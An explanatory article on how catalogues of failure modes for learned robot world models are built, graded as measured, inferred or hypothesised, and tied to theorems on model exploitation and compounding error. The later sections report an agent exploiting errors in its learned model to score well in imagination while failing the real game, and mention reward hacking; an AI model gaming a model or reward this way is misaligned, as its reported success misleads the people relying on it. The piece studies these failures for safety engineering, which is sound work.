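# Taxonomies of failure modes for learned world models in robot planning: how a catalogue is built and validated

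## World models, planners and what counts as a failure mode

In robotics, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen to a scene if a robot takes given actions. A planner proposes sequences of actions, scores the outcome the model predicts for each, and picks one to execute. This lets a robot compare many possible futures without moving, and a new task may need only a new goal, with no further training. Planning this way can fail because the model predicts the wrong outcome, such as a firm grip on a cup that will in fact slip, or because the score ranks a poor outcome above a good one. Researchers collect such failures in catalogues. A catalogue lists failure classes, each with a name and a stated rule for deciding whether a case belongs to it, and a taxonomy is the scheme that organises the list.

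In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested a simple design on video games, drawing on work going back to 1990. One network compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list, and a very small controller chose the actions. Later groups have used world models on real robot arms, where a wrong prediction can make the robot drop a cup.

### The planning loop

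In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave a real Franka, a common research arm, the task of picking up a cup from a table. They specified the task only by a goal image from the robot's two cameras, in which the cup is already off the table.

A neural network called the encoder turns the current camera images into a grid of numbers called the latent state, and does the same for the goal image. The planner then proposes many action sequences. Each action is a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, uses that prediction as input to predict the state after the second, and continues up to the planning horizon. The resulting series of states is called a predicted rollout. The planner scores each rollout by the distance between its last predicted state and the goal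 state. The robot executes the beginning of the best sequence, the cameras take new images, and the procedure repeats.

In symbols, if z is the current latent state, z_goal the encoded goal and P the world model, the planner looks for the actions a₁ … a_H that minimise

‖P(z, a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal‖

where H is the horizon and the double bars stand for a distance. Zholus and colleagues add up absolute differences; Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, add up squared ones.

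This scheme, called model predictive control, optimises a plan over a short horizon, executes only the start of it, then optimises again from the latest observation. Systems differ in how much of the plan they execute before replanning. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained their model on about 62 hours of robot video and executed a single action each time, while *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes a robot that carries out the initial portion of each plan. Frequent replanning corrects many small errors. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of where the model predicted, the next image shows it there, and the new plan starts from that position. But frequent replanning also requires more computation. With the largest model of Zholus and colleagues, planning took several seconds even on multiple graphics processors.

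No planner can try every sequence, since each action consists of several continuous numbers and the possibilities multiply with every step. All four groups use the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

1. Set up a bell curve for every number in the plan, at first a wide one centred on "do not move".
2. Draw a batch of action sequences from the curves, run each through the world model and score the results.
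3. Keep the best few sequences and discard the rest.
4. Shift each curve's centre to the average of the sequences kept, and match its width to their spread.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then return the final centres as the plan.

In the cup example, the first batch of sequences moves the gripper in all directions. Those that bring it down towards the cup score best, so the next batch clusters around them. Assran and colleagues drew 800 sequences in each of ten rounds, predicting 8,000 outcomes for each executed action. This took 16 seconds on one processor, planning one step ahead. Zholus and colleagues start each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by the steps already executed, and limit every movement to 5 cm.

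Some of the method's weaknesses do not come from the world model. For example, the planner will not choose a good grasp if no sample comes near it, even if the model would have predicted its outcome accurately. The search also concentrates where predicted scores are best, including where they are good only because the model is wrong. This problem is known as model exploitation.

### What the model predicts and what an observer can inspect

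Some world models predict images. An engineer can play the predicted video of a grasp beside the video of the executed one and see that the predicted cup passes through the fingers. No other type of world model gives so direct a view of its predictions, but the view can mislead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, that realistic pictures may hide errors of cause and physics. Image prediction is also slow. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model, each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many samples per round as the model they compared it with. At that rate, a single pick-and-place takes over an hour. In a closer comparison, Song and colleagues used the same training data and visual encoder for both models, and their latent model planned 13.9 times faster than the video-generation baseline.

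Other models predict only the compact latent state. Nobody can find the cup by looking at this grid of numbers, so observers check the predictions indirectly. They can encode the image that the camera later records and measure how far the prediction was from it, which gives the size of an error but not its content. They can also train a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. The planner never uses these pictures, however, and they can include content that the world model didn't predict. The decoder of Zholus and colleagues, for example, has to generate the video frames between the encoded ones. A third method is to train a probe, a small readout that recovers a physical quantity such as position from the latent state. *LeWorldModel* (2026) combines probes with a test of whether the model's surprise, measured in latent space, identifies physically impossible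 sequences. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the cup's position, but not whether the planner's score depends on it.

The model in *DexLatentWorld* falls between those that predict images and those that predict only latent states. It predicts how a cloud of three-dimensional points will move, and an observer can read the gripper's predicted path directly from the points.

A third type predicts little beyond rewards and values, a value being the total reward expected from a state onwards. The best-known case is MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and Atari games. MuZero's model, as described in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), forms an internal state, steps it forward through a series of actions, and learns by matching its predicted rewards to recorded rewards and its predicted values to estimates from a tree search. This training does not require the internal state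 to resemble the scene. For the cup, such a model would predict a number for a grasp, say 0.8, but not where the cup would go. An observer can check little more than whether that number matches the reward the robot then collects. This comparison can still be informative. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that prediction errors grew quickly with the horizon, even for MuZero's own policy, and that value predictions were poor for unfamiliar policies.

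### Planning, training and evaluation

Planning is one of three uses of a world model. Another is to train a policy, a function that maps observations directly to actions, on data the model generates. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside their model's predictions, then moved it to the actual game. Today, a common reason to train a policy instead of planning is the amount of computation planning requires. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) tried planning using the cross-entropy method with a large model on a robot that had to push a cube. Even with a single refinement round per action, running 128 parallel rollouts in real time needed at least 16 high-end H200 processors, so the researchers trained a policy instead.

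The remaining use is evaluation, in which developers run a policy in the model instead of the real environment and judge it by the imagined results. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) cites Gemini Robotics policies, which were tested in a simulator built on the video model Veo. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats evaluation as a separate problem, because success in the other roles does not show that a model can predict whether a policy would complete a task. *PiL-World* (2026) tests this by starting an imagined run and a real run from the same observation, with the same instruction and policy, and checking whether the imagined run follows the real one.

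The same error has different consequences in each use. Suppose a model predicts that a cup held by its very edge will stay in the gripper. A planner will choose edge grips, and the next camera image will show the cup back on the table. A policy trained on those predictions may learn the edge grip and keep using it when the model is no longer running, a risk that Wang and colleagues point out. When the model is used for evaluation, no arm moves, and a clumsy policy gets a good score.

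### Fault, prediction error, bad decision, task failure and harm

"The robot failed" can refer to any of several events. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004, gave computer engineers a stricter vocabulary. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error. A robot that plans needs two more terms, because a choice lies between the wrong prediction and the dropped cup, and damage may or may not follow the drop. That gives five:

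- A **fault** is a defect in the training data, the model, the cameras, the score or the code.
- A **prediction error** is a difference between a predicted rollout and what happens when the robot executes the same actions.
- A **bad decision** is the choice of an action sequence when a better one was available.
- A **task failure** is an executed run that breaks the task's success rule.
- **Harm** is injury to people or damage to the surroundings.

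Each can occur without the next. If the training videos contained no glass cups, that fault produces no prediction error as long as the arm handles only china mugs. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Assran and colleagues found a real fault of this general kind. Their model has to infer the directions of movement from the camera image alone, which is an ill-defined problem when the robot's base is out of view, so they tried camera positions by hand until one worked well. The weakness does little damage while the camera stays there, but moving the camera may activate it.

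Prediction errors often don't change the planner's decision. For example, three candidate grasps might leave the gripper 4, 7 and 11 cm from the right spot, while the model predicts 2, 5 and 9 cm. Every prediction is wrong, but the planner still picks the best grasp. If the model instead predicts 1 cm for the grasp that ends 11 cm away, the planner picks the worst. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation among plans, such as their order, their feasibility or the action selected. In a milder case, from one reaching test by Assran and colleagues, the best-scoring movement was in the right direction but only about half the correct size. A robot that replans can cover the rest in later steps, and the arm came within 4 cm of its goal in all three of their reaching tests.

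A bad decision does not always spoil the task either. Assran and colleagues observed that the easiest way to grasp a cup is to put one finger inside and grip the rim, and that slightly inaccurate actions miss the rim. If the gripper closes on air but the cup is still standing in the next image, a new plan can still succeed. Avižienis and colleagues list overwriting as one reason an error may never become a failure, and a new observation overwrites an outdated prediction.

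Whether a run counts as a task failure depends on the written rule. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) counts a cup placement as successful only if the cup's centre is within 5 cm of the target's, and the cup is within 15 degrees of upright and stays stable for two seconds after release, all within 60 seconds of robot time. An arm still holding the cup over the target at the end has failed, even though it has done no harm. The same run can also pass one rule and fail another. In the tests of Zholus and colleagues, an arm that drops an object twice and then delivers it to the target passes Pick and Place but would fail Object Lift, which requires the object to be in the air when the episode ends.

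The later events can also happen without the earlier ones. The arm may deliver the cup correctly but knock over a glass on the way, which is harm without task failure. A well-chosen grasp may fail because someone bumps the table. A planner that averages its best action sequences can decide badly even with a perfect model. If half of those sequences pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the bottle. Wang and colleagues advise against blaming the predictive model for every collision, because the cost function or the translation of plans into motor commands may have been at fault.

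### The unit of classification

The builders of a catalogue have to decide which of these events to classify before they list any. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived 12 failure modes from 695 incidents with AI agents. Their first requirement for the taxonomy was a defined unit of classification, because, they argued, errors, harms, risks and failures of function are not interchangeable. They chose as their unit a breakdown between an agent and the people using or encountering it, and removed 68 of 950 candidate incidents because the trouble had not arisen in that interaction.

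Suppose the arm lifts a glass by its edge and the glass falls and breaks. The episode involves a gap in the training data, a wrongly predicted grip, a poor choice of grasp, a dropped glass and shards on the floor. A catalogue that lists all five as sibling classes counts one event five times. Two people could file the same video under different headings without either being wrong, and the share of failures in each class would mean little. The remedy is to classify failures at one level and record the other levels as attributes of the case. Avižienis and colleagues keep faults and failures in separate schemes for a similar reason. They describe faults from eight viewpoints and judge 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely.

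The choice of level is less obvious. Task failures are easy to count but reveal little about their causes. The largest model tested by Zholus and colleagues completed the Object Lift task in half of its 30 episodes, but that success rate does not distinguish missed grasps from early releases. They also noticed that models below 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after grasping. This is more specific, but it does not show whether the prediction, the score or the sampling was responsible. Prediction errors are closer to the cause, but there are a great many of them and most may not matter. Decision-critical errors seem to be the best unit for a catalogue about planning, but they depend on the planner and its candidate plans as well as on the model, so each entry has to name the planner.

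How detailed a catalogue should be also depends on its use. An engineer diagnosing why a robot's gripper keeps missing the object needs classes that point to different components, and observations that distinguish those classes. The class "robot base outside the camera's view" helps because the engineer can respond by moving the camera, whereas "missed the rim" only describes the video. A test designer needs to know the conditions under which a class appears. In the trials by Assran and colleagues, grasping the cup required accurate positioning and grasping the box required opening the fingers wide enough, so a test with only cups would have missed the difficulty with finger opening.

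A catalogue meant to guide repair must link each class of failure to a change that removes it. Zholus and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably do better at reaching around an obstacle, which they attributed to training on predictions only two steps long. When they reran the final phase of training with ten-step predictions and sharper images, performance rose steadily with training compute. Because they made both changes at once, the result is stronger evidence that the repair works than that short predictions caused the failure.

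The most demanding use of a catalogue is in a safety argument, a reasoned case that a robot may work near people. The argument requires estimates of how often each class of failure will occur and how bad the consequences will be, which Avižienis and colleagues call fault forecasting. It must also distinguish classes that researchers have measured from those they have only inferred or proposed. A clean test record cannot replace the estimates, because a robot that never hit anything in its trials may still have a model that leaves out a hazard.

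## Measured, inferred and hypothesised failure classes

Catalogues often mix failures that researchers have counted with ones they have only hypothesised. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), a protocol for publishing AI-assisted claims so that others can check them, is unusually open about this difference, which the names of its five failure classes don't show. Two of the classes rest on outside evidence. Two more are "analytic, adversarial failure hypotheses", because no direct evidence shows how common they are. For the fifth, evidence supports the general problem but not the exact terms the protocol uses.

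A catalogue can avoid this by giving every entry one of three statuses. These are working definitions, not an established standard:

- **Measured**: someone has counted instances of the failure with a stated test in a stated system. To check this status, ask for the test, the number of failures and the number of cases examined.
- **Inferred**: the failure follows by argument from measurements or theorems, but nobody has tested for it directly. To check, write out the premises and the step from them to the conclusion. Each premise has to be measured or proved.
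- **Hypothesised**: someone has proposed the failure from analogy or analysis, and no instance is on record in the system concerned. The proposer should be able to name an observation that would settle the matter.

The statuses describe the kind of support a claim has, not how certain it is. An inferred claim can be nearly certain if a sound proof supports it, and a badly designed test can produce a measured claim that is wrong.

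### Similar schemes in other fields

The closest match for these terms comes from geology. The U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980) sorts deposits into measured, indicated, inferred, hypothetical and speculative. A measured deposit has sampling points so close together that its size, shape and mineral content are well established. A deposit is inferred when geologists assume that a known body continues beyond the part they sampled. A hypothetical deposit is undiscovered, but geologists can reasonably expect it because similar bodies exist in the same district. Profitability has a separate scale because prices change faster than the geology does.

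The analogy with geology is inexact because a geologist infers more of something already found, whereas an engineer can infer a failure that nobody has yet seen. But two of the geologists' guidelines apply well to failure classes. Under the first, every estimate must state its area, date and author. Under the second, if a mine makes money from an unusually thin seam because the equipment is already there, that does not justify classifying thin seams elsewhere as reserves.

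The closest equivalent among AI catalogues is ATLAS, a public list of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" field with three values. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes how users can now filter the list by maturity. The scale records how close the setting was to real use, but not whether anyone measured how often the attack works. An attack seen once in a real incident therefore ranks above one whose success rate was carefully measured in the laboratory.

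*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) classifies risks only as "observed" or "anticipated". This is too coarse for robot planning, because "anticipated" would cover both failures that follow from a theorem and failures that are only guesses.

### Directness of evidence and level of outcome

The most detailed scheme for world models themselves is in *Towards Safe World Models*, where Wang and colleagues code each claim separately instead of giving a whole paper one label. They record two things about the evidence. The first is directness, meaning which part of the system the study isolated:

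- E1, direct evidence: the study evaluates a learned predictor, its internal state, its predicted rollouts or its contribution to planning.
- E2, interface evidence: the study evaluates a neighbouring component through which a world-model error could pass, such as a stand-alone trajectory predictor.
- E3, system evidence: the study evaluates a whole robot or controller without isolating the world model.
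- E4, background evidence: the source supplies terms, a general mechanism or a summary of other work.

The second is the level of outcome the study reached. Model-level evidence concerns whether predictions are right. Planning-level evidence concerns how the planner uses them, such as whether it ranks candidate plans correctly. Behaviour-level evidence comes from executed runs and includes collisions and near misses. Operational evidence comes from a system kept in service and includes how long it takes to recover and whether an update brings back an old fault.

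How direct the evidence is and what level it reaches vary independently. A direct study may stop at the model level, and a test on real hardware can still be E1 if it isolates the predictor. Wang and colleagues give the example of OccWorld, a driving model that predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. The evidence is direct, and it reaches the planning level because researchers compared planned paths offline. It does not establish that a car following those plans would be safe.

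They also summarise each study with a fixed template, which has fields for the operating conditions, the model version, what the method changes, the metric, the test data and the deepest consequence shown. If a field is empty, they mark the claim incomplete rather than filling the field by interpretation.

Neither scale was designed to separate tested claims from argued ones, though E4 comes close. A single E1 experiment can yield both a measured failure rate and an inferred cause, so the status of a claim (measured, inferred or hypothesised) works best as a third label beside the other two.

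### A status belongs to a claim about a system

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations of a Franka arm moving a cup, then executed the altered versions to find out which ones failed. They fine-tuned a world model on successful demonstrations alone and used it to predict the failing runs. In 27 of 30 cases, the prediction was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

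| Claim | Status | Directness | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts success for cup runs that fail | Measured | E1 | Model |
| Training data made up mostly of successes caused this | Inferred | E1, from retraining | Model |
| The planner of a deployed robot will seek out such errors | Hypothesised | No test yet | Needs planning-level evidence or deeper |

The second claim is inferred from the effect of changing the training data. When Xu and colleagues added altered runs, both failed and successful, the share of success-like predictions fell to about a third. That makes the data a plausible cause, but a fix can work without revealing what caused the problem, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to have identified a mechanism inside the model. The problem may not even have been too few failures. In a matched comparison in simulation, failures freshly collected from the robot's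 own policy helped far less than altered demonstrations, so the model may instead have lacked examples of different actions from the same starting point.

The third claim has less evidence to support it. The failing actions came from altered demonstrations rather than a planner's search, so the count does not show which errors a planner would find. The planner might never propose those actions, or it might find worse ones.

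Even the measured claim holds only for that model, arm and task. Xu and colleagues tested one released model in simulation on several groups of LIBERO benchmark tasks. The model gave a success-like value to 79% of failing runs in one group and 2.5% in another. An entry that reads "optimism bias: measured" without naming the system or conditions could refer to either result.

The same reasoning applies when a catalogue moves from one robot to another. Suppose a team measures missed grasps in a simulator, then installs a warehouse robot that has a different gripper and cameras and handles shiny packaging. For that robot, the class is hypothesised. It becomes inferred if the team can argue from measured similarities, such as the same model version and range of movements, and measured once someone counts missed grasps in the warehouse. Drug regulators use a similar rule. Under the European Medicines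 Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), a side effect known from related drugs, but not described as occurring with the product itself, normally counts only as a "potential risk".

A new robot resets only the status and rate of each failure class, so the catalogue can still accumulate knowledge. The definition and test carry over, and the warehouse team can use them to decide what to look for first. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) similarly proposes reusable descriptions of single language-model risks but advises against transferring a whole taxonomy-based assessment from one model or context to another, because not every risk is present in every deployment.

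In their study of AI agent incidents, Wang and colleagues (the Carnegie Mellon group, not the survey's) argue that staged failures and threat models describe what a system might do, but not which breakdowns recur in use. They excluded 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That rule would be too strict for a robot catalogue, which should warn people before the first accident, but the distinction is a good reason to keep laboratory and deployment counts in separate entries.

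### Hard cases

**A theorem.** *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as a reversed preference. Let J_real(π) be the total reward a policy π can expect in reality, with later rewards discounted, and J_model(π) the total the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

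The paper proves that in any large set of policies, such as the set of all policies that may change over time, some pair must rank in opposite orders in the model and in reality, unless the two rankings are identical or all policies score the same in one of them. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

For a system that meets those assumptions, the claim that some reversed pair exists is inferred and very secure. A robot arm moves through continuous positions, so applying the theorem to it requires a further premise, which the entry should list. More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish how often reversed pairs occur. It doesn't show that a planner sampling a few hundred action sequences will come across one, or that the loss would matter if it did, so the claim about the deployed planner stays hypothesised.

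A failure class may rest on a single anecdote, such as an engineer's memory that the arm once planned a path through a glass. If no record survives, the class is hypothesised, however trustworthy the engineer. If the log contains both the predicted and the executed rollout, and a stated test confirms the mismatch, the claim that the failure happened once is measured. The failure rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many runs had no such failure.

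*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, has stricter entry requirements. It admits a report only if it describes a specific failure under identifiable conditions, links to a permanent primary source, and has a fully understood root cause. The last condition is realistic for ordinary software, where the people compiling the catalogue could trace the bug through the code and check the fix. It would leave a catalogue of learned-model failures almost empty, since nobody can point to the line of code that makes a network wrongly predict a firm grip. The first two conditions are still worth keeping, and such a catalogue can record the cause as a separate claim with its own status.

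*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, includes a case in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The instruction given to the model includes the words "but failed", yet the model generates a clean, successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data dominated by successes. But the model may also be ignoring most of the instruction, in which case "but failed" would make no difference regardless of the training data. Both explanations predict the same video. One way to separate them would be to ask for a completely different task from the same starting image. If the model still generates a video of the carton being lifted, the instruction is probably having little effect.

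Until someone runs such a test, only the symptom has been measured, not its causes. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which labels failed robot runs, therefore restricts its labels to visible behaviour. It has an "indeterminate" category for cases where, for example, something blocks the camera's view of the decisive moment. The survey by Wang and colleagues tries to assign causes by placing each failure at the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. If the evidence can't identify that stage, the survey leaves the cause unresolved or lists several candidates.

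**A failure judged by an automated grader.** On one set of 15 failed cup runs, the automated measure used by Xu and colleagues scored 13 of the model's predictions as success-like. The measure compares numerical encodings of the images, so a prediction could come out nearer to the recorded success because the arm is in a similar place, even if the cup is not. That count is measured, but the claim that the model predicts success in 13 of 15 failures is inferred, because it assumes the measure is accurate. People could check this assumption by judging the outcomes in the predicted videos without knowing the scores. The same caution applies to the 27 of 30 above, which came from the same kind of measure.

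*RoboGaze* (2026) uses vision-language models to find faults in videos that world models generate. It defines a failure as a property of the video, so an empty report means that no fault was visible in the sampled frames. A robot may still be unable to carry out the motion. Three of its 30 failure types cover cases where the frames don't show whether a fault occurred. Without such types, a grader has to count every unclear video as either a failure or a success.

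*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instructs its grader to give each failure a confidence score based on the strength of the evidence, and to keep the score below 0.7 when the finding rests mainly on the grader's inference about what should have happened. A catalogue could classify such findings as inferred even when a program has counted hundreds of them.

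### What a catalogue entry contains

An entry needs enough detail for a second team to repeat the count and to disagree with the interpretation. The cup result would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The model predicts a successful outcome for actions that fail when executed |
| Inclusion rule | The arm executed the actions, the run failed, and the prediction scored as success-like |
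| Test | Compare the predicted final images with recorded images of a success and a failure, and note which is closer |
| Rate with interval | 27 of 30, or 90% (95% interval about 74–97%) |
| System | World model fine-tuned on successful demonstrations only; Franka Research 3 arm |
| Conditions | Cup pick-and-place; failing actions made by altering demonstrations; no planner |
| Status | Measured for the test score; inferred for the definition, until human judges confirm the score |
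| Rival explanations | The test overcounts; the model responds weakly to all actions, not just failing ones |
| Source and date | Xu and colleagues, October 2026 |

The definition states what the class means, and the inclusion rule determines whether a particular run belongs to it. When the rule selects different runs from those the definition describes, as it does here if the score overcounts, the status has to be split.

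An inclusion rule must also settle when two similar cases belong to the same class. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* treats two failures as different if preventing one would not prevent the other. For example, a robot can drop a cup because its grip is too weak or because its gripper opens too early, but extra grip force fixes only the first problem.

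The interval is included because failure tables often rest on very few cases. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) sorts 10 failed episodes from a simulated benchmark into five types and attributes about 40% to errors of perception. It calls the percentages descriptive because the sample is small. Four cases out of 10 would give a 95% interval of about 17% to 69%, which is too wide for an engineer to judge whether perception is the main problem. Another type accounts for about 25%, which would be two and a half episodes, so the shares can't be simple counts of whole episodes. The paper doesn't print the raw counts, which would have explained the discrepancy.

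Even a well-calculated interval covers only chance variation. The interval in the cup entry pools two rounds of testing, which gave 15 of 15 and 12 of 15, and is calculated as if all 30 predictions were independent. It does not cover errors from a faulty score or from using a different cup.

### Promoting, demoting and retiring a class

A catalogue needs rules for reclassifying and removing entries, or readers will take old guesses for facts just because they have stayed on the list. In drug safety, *Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company Janssen turned European guidance into three decision procedures, one each for identified risks, potential risks and missing information. A potential risk becomes an identified one when the evidence for a causal link grows stronger. It leaves the plan if accumulating data do not support the link, or if no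 further study could reasonably be expected to clarify it. The procedures substantially shortened the lists for most products, and regulators agreed to the changes with few exceptions.

Promoting a failure class is simpler than demoting one. A hypothesised class becomes inferred when someone writes down an argument whose premises are all measured or proved. It becomes measured when someone runs the stated test in the named system and reports both the number of failures and the number of trials. A vivid video or a second expert's agreement is not enough for either step.

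If a premise behind an inferred class turns out to be false, the class goes back to hypothesised. If human judges reject a grader's verdicts, a measured class loses that status until someone repeats the count with a better test. When the model version, camera position or planner changes, the old entry stays measured for the old system, and the team opens a new entry for the changed one, usually as hypothesised or inferred.

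Before anyone treats a failure class as solved because its failure rate is low, the test should show that the model can still recognise success. In the LIBERO group where the released model gave success-like values to only 2.5% of failing runs, it also gave failure-like values to 99.7% of successful runs, which means it was predicting failure almost everywhere.

A failure class should rarely be retired from the catalogue. Three grounds seem sufficient: the class duplicates another, the system is no longer in service, or an adequate test has failed to find the failure. To be adequate, a test must have detected the failure elsewhere and been run enough times without finding it. After 30 runs with no instance, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still nearly 10%. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs with no instance.

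The drug rules also allow removal when no further study would help, but a robot catalogue should not. A risk management plan is partly a list of work to do, so an item that nobody can investigate serves no purpose there, whereas a safety argument has to account for it. If a failure is too rare or too dangerous to test, it should remain in the catalogue as hypothesised, with the reason nobody has tested it. Retired entries should stay readable, with the date and the evidence, so a team that meets the failure again can reopen the old entry.

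## Failure classes derived from theory

A theorem can justify including a failure class in a catalogue before anyone has seen a robot fail that way, provided the robot meets the theorem's assumptions. For planning with learned models, the useful results concern models that rank two courses of action in the wrong order and small errors that add up over a long predicted rollout. Both problems are more likely to affect the chosen plan when the planner searches through many candidates.

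### The fireball game

Researchers saw the first problem, policies that exploit errors in the model, well before they had theorems about it. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned world model to dodge fireballs in a game. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from firing and sometimes made a forming fireball vanish, neither of which works in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber argued that such a policy usually leads to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's hidden state, which made these errors easier to find.

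Scores are the number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100. With the randomness of the model's predictions set low, the trained agent averaged 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play at 210. The agent didn't need to find an exploit to score so well in the model, because at this setting the predicted monsters never fired, whatever it did, and almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum. With more randomness the gap disappeared, and at the best setting the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

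According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, researchers were already using "exploit" in this sense in 1996. The phrase "model exploitation" became established only after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and another from 2019.

### Value inversion

A model is exploitable, as defined earlier, if it reverses the real order of some pair of policies, so that J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π). This reversal is called a value inversion. For example, if the reward is 1 for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its chance of success, ignoring discounting.

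| Policy | Reality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the body of the cup | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Grip the rim | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Model A is exploitable because a planner that uses it picks the rim, which lowers the chance of success by 0.30. Model B has larger errors (0.40 for each grip, compared with 0.05 and 0.35 for Model A), but it ranks the two grips correctly, so the planner picks the body. Prediction error alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is exploitable.

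The definition assumes that the model and reality share the same states, actions, starting conditions, rewards and discount, and differ only in the consequences of actions. When the flaw is in the reward instead, the corresponding problem is called reward hacking. Two kinds of model can never produce an inversion. An equivalent model ranks every pair of policies as reality does, however wrong the values it assigns them. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, as the low-randomness fireball model nearly did.

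### Where inversions must exist

The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and at least two but finitely many actions, that every state is reachable, and that the discount factor is below 1. They exclude equivalent models, trivial models, and tasks in which every policy has the same true return.

The first result covers non-stationary policies, which may act differently in the same state at different times. On the set of all such policies, every remaining model is exploitable. Suppose the body grip has a real value of 0.90 and the rim grip 0.60, but the model gives both 0.80. This is only a tie, but because the model isn't trivial, it must give some third policy a different value, say 1.00 for a handle grip that works half the time. A policy that uses the handle in one run out of ten and the rim in the rest then has a predicted value of 0.82 and a real value of 0.59. The model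 therefore ranks it above the body grip, although its real value is far lower. If the model had rated the handle below the other two, mixing a little of it into the body grip would have produced an inversion with the rim grip.

The second result covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It requires the policy set to contain an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The proof uses small adjustments to these probabilities. If an adjustment raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, the original and adjusted policies form an inverted pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in the subset, the model must rank all policies correctly, which makes it equivalent.

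The result still holds when a robot is limited to sensible behaviour, such as the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best achievable value, however small the margin, or the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

A planner, however, compares a finite list of action sequences, and the theorem does not cover finite sets. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has a different reward function that adds or removes ties but reverses no preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that this guarantee does not extend to world models. In its example, which has two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between, whatever the transitions are. Every possible model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so none adds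 or removes a tie.

No model can be exploited in the counterexample, so it does not prove that planners with short lists of policies get exploited too. It shows only that there may be no model that ranks the policies differently from reality without reversing a pair. General conditions for finite sets remain an open question, but a particular list can still be safe. For example, if the model's error on every policy is at most 0.05 and the real values all lie more than 0.10 apart, the model cannot reverse any pair.

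### Why existence gives neither frequency nor severity

A set of 1,000 policies contains 499,500 pairs, and a model counts as exploitable whether it reverses the order of one pair or half of them. How often a planner compares a reversed pair depends on the planner's sampling method, its starting point and the task.

Severity can vary just as widely. A model that reverses the ranking of two policies worth 0.90 and 0.89 meets the definition as fully as one that reverses the ranking of policies worth 0.90 and 0.10. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples of exploitable models, where the highest possible value is 10. The largest inversion is 4.35 in one model and 0.66 in the other, even though the second has the larger worst-case transition error.

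A model can be exploitable in theory even if a planner gains almost nothing from the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and found small differences. The paper suggests a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step as reasons, but doesn't assume that its models for other tasks are as accurate.

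### Compounding error

An inversion can result from tiny errors at each step. The simulation lemma is the standard result on how far such errors can add up. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that learns a model while exploring. If every transition probability and payoff in the model is close enough to the true one, every policy's predicted return is within a chosen tolerance of its real return. Doubling the horizon or the number of states cuts the permitted model error to a quarter or less.

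Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version by tracking overlap, the share of probability that the model and reality place on the same outcomes. Suppose the overlap for a single step is at least 98% from every state. After two steps at least 98% of 98% remains, and after 30 steps at least

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

If each predicted step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18% in 10 steps, 45% in 30 steps, and 87% in 100 steps.

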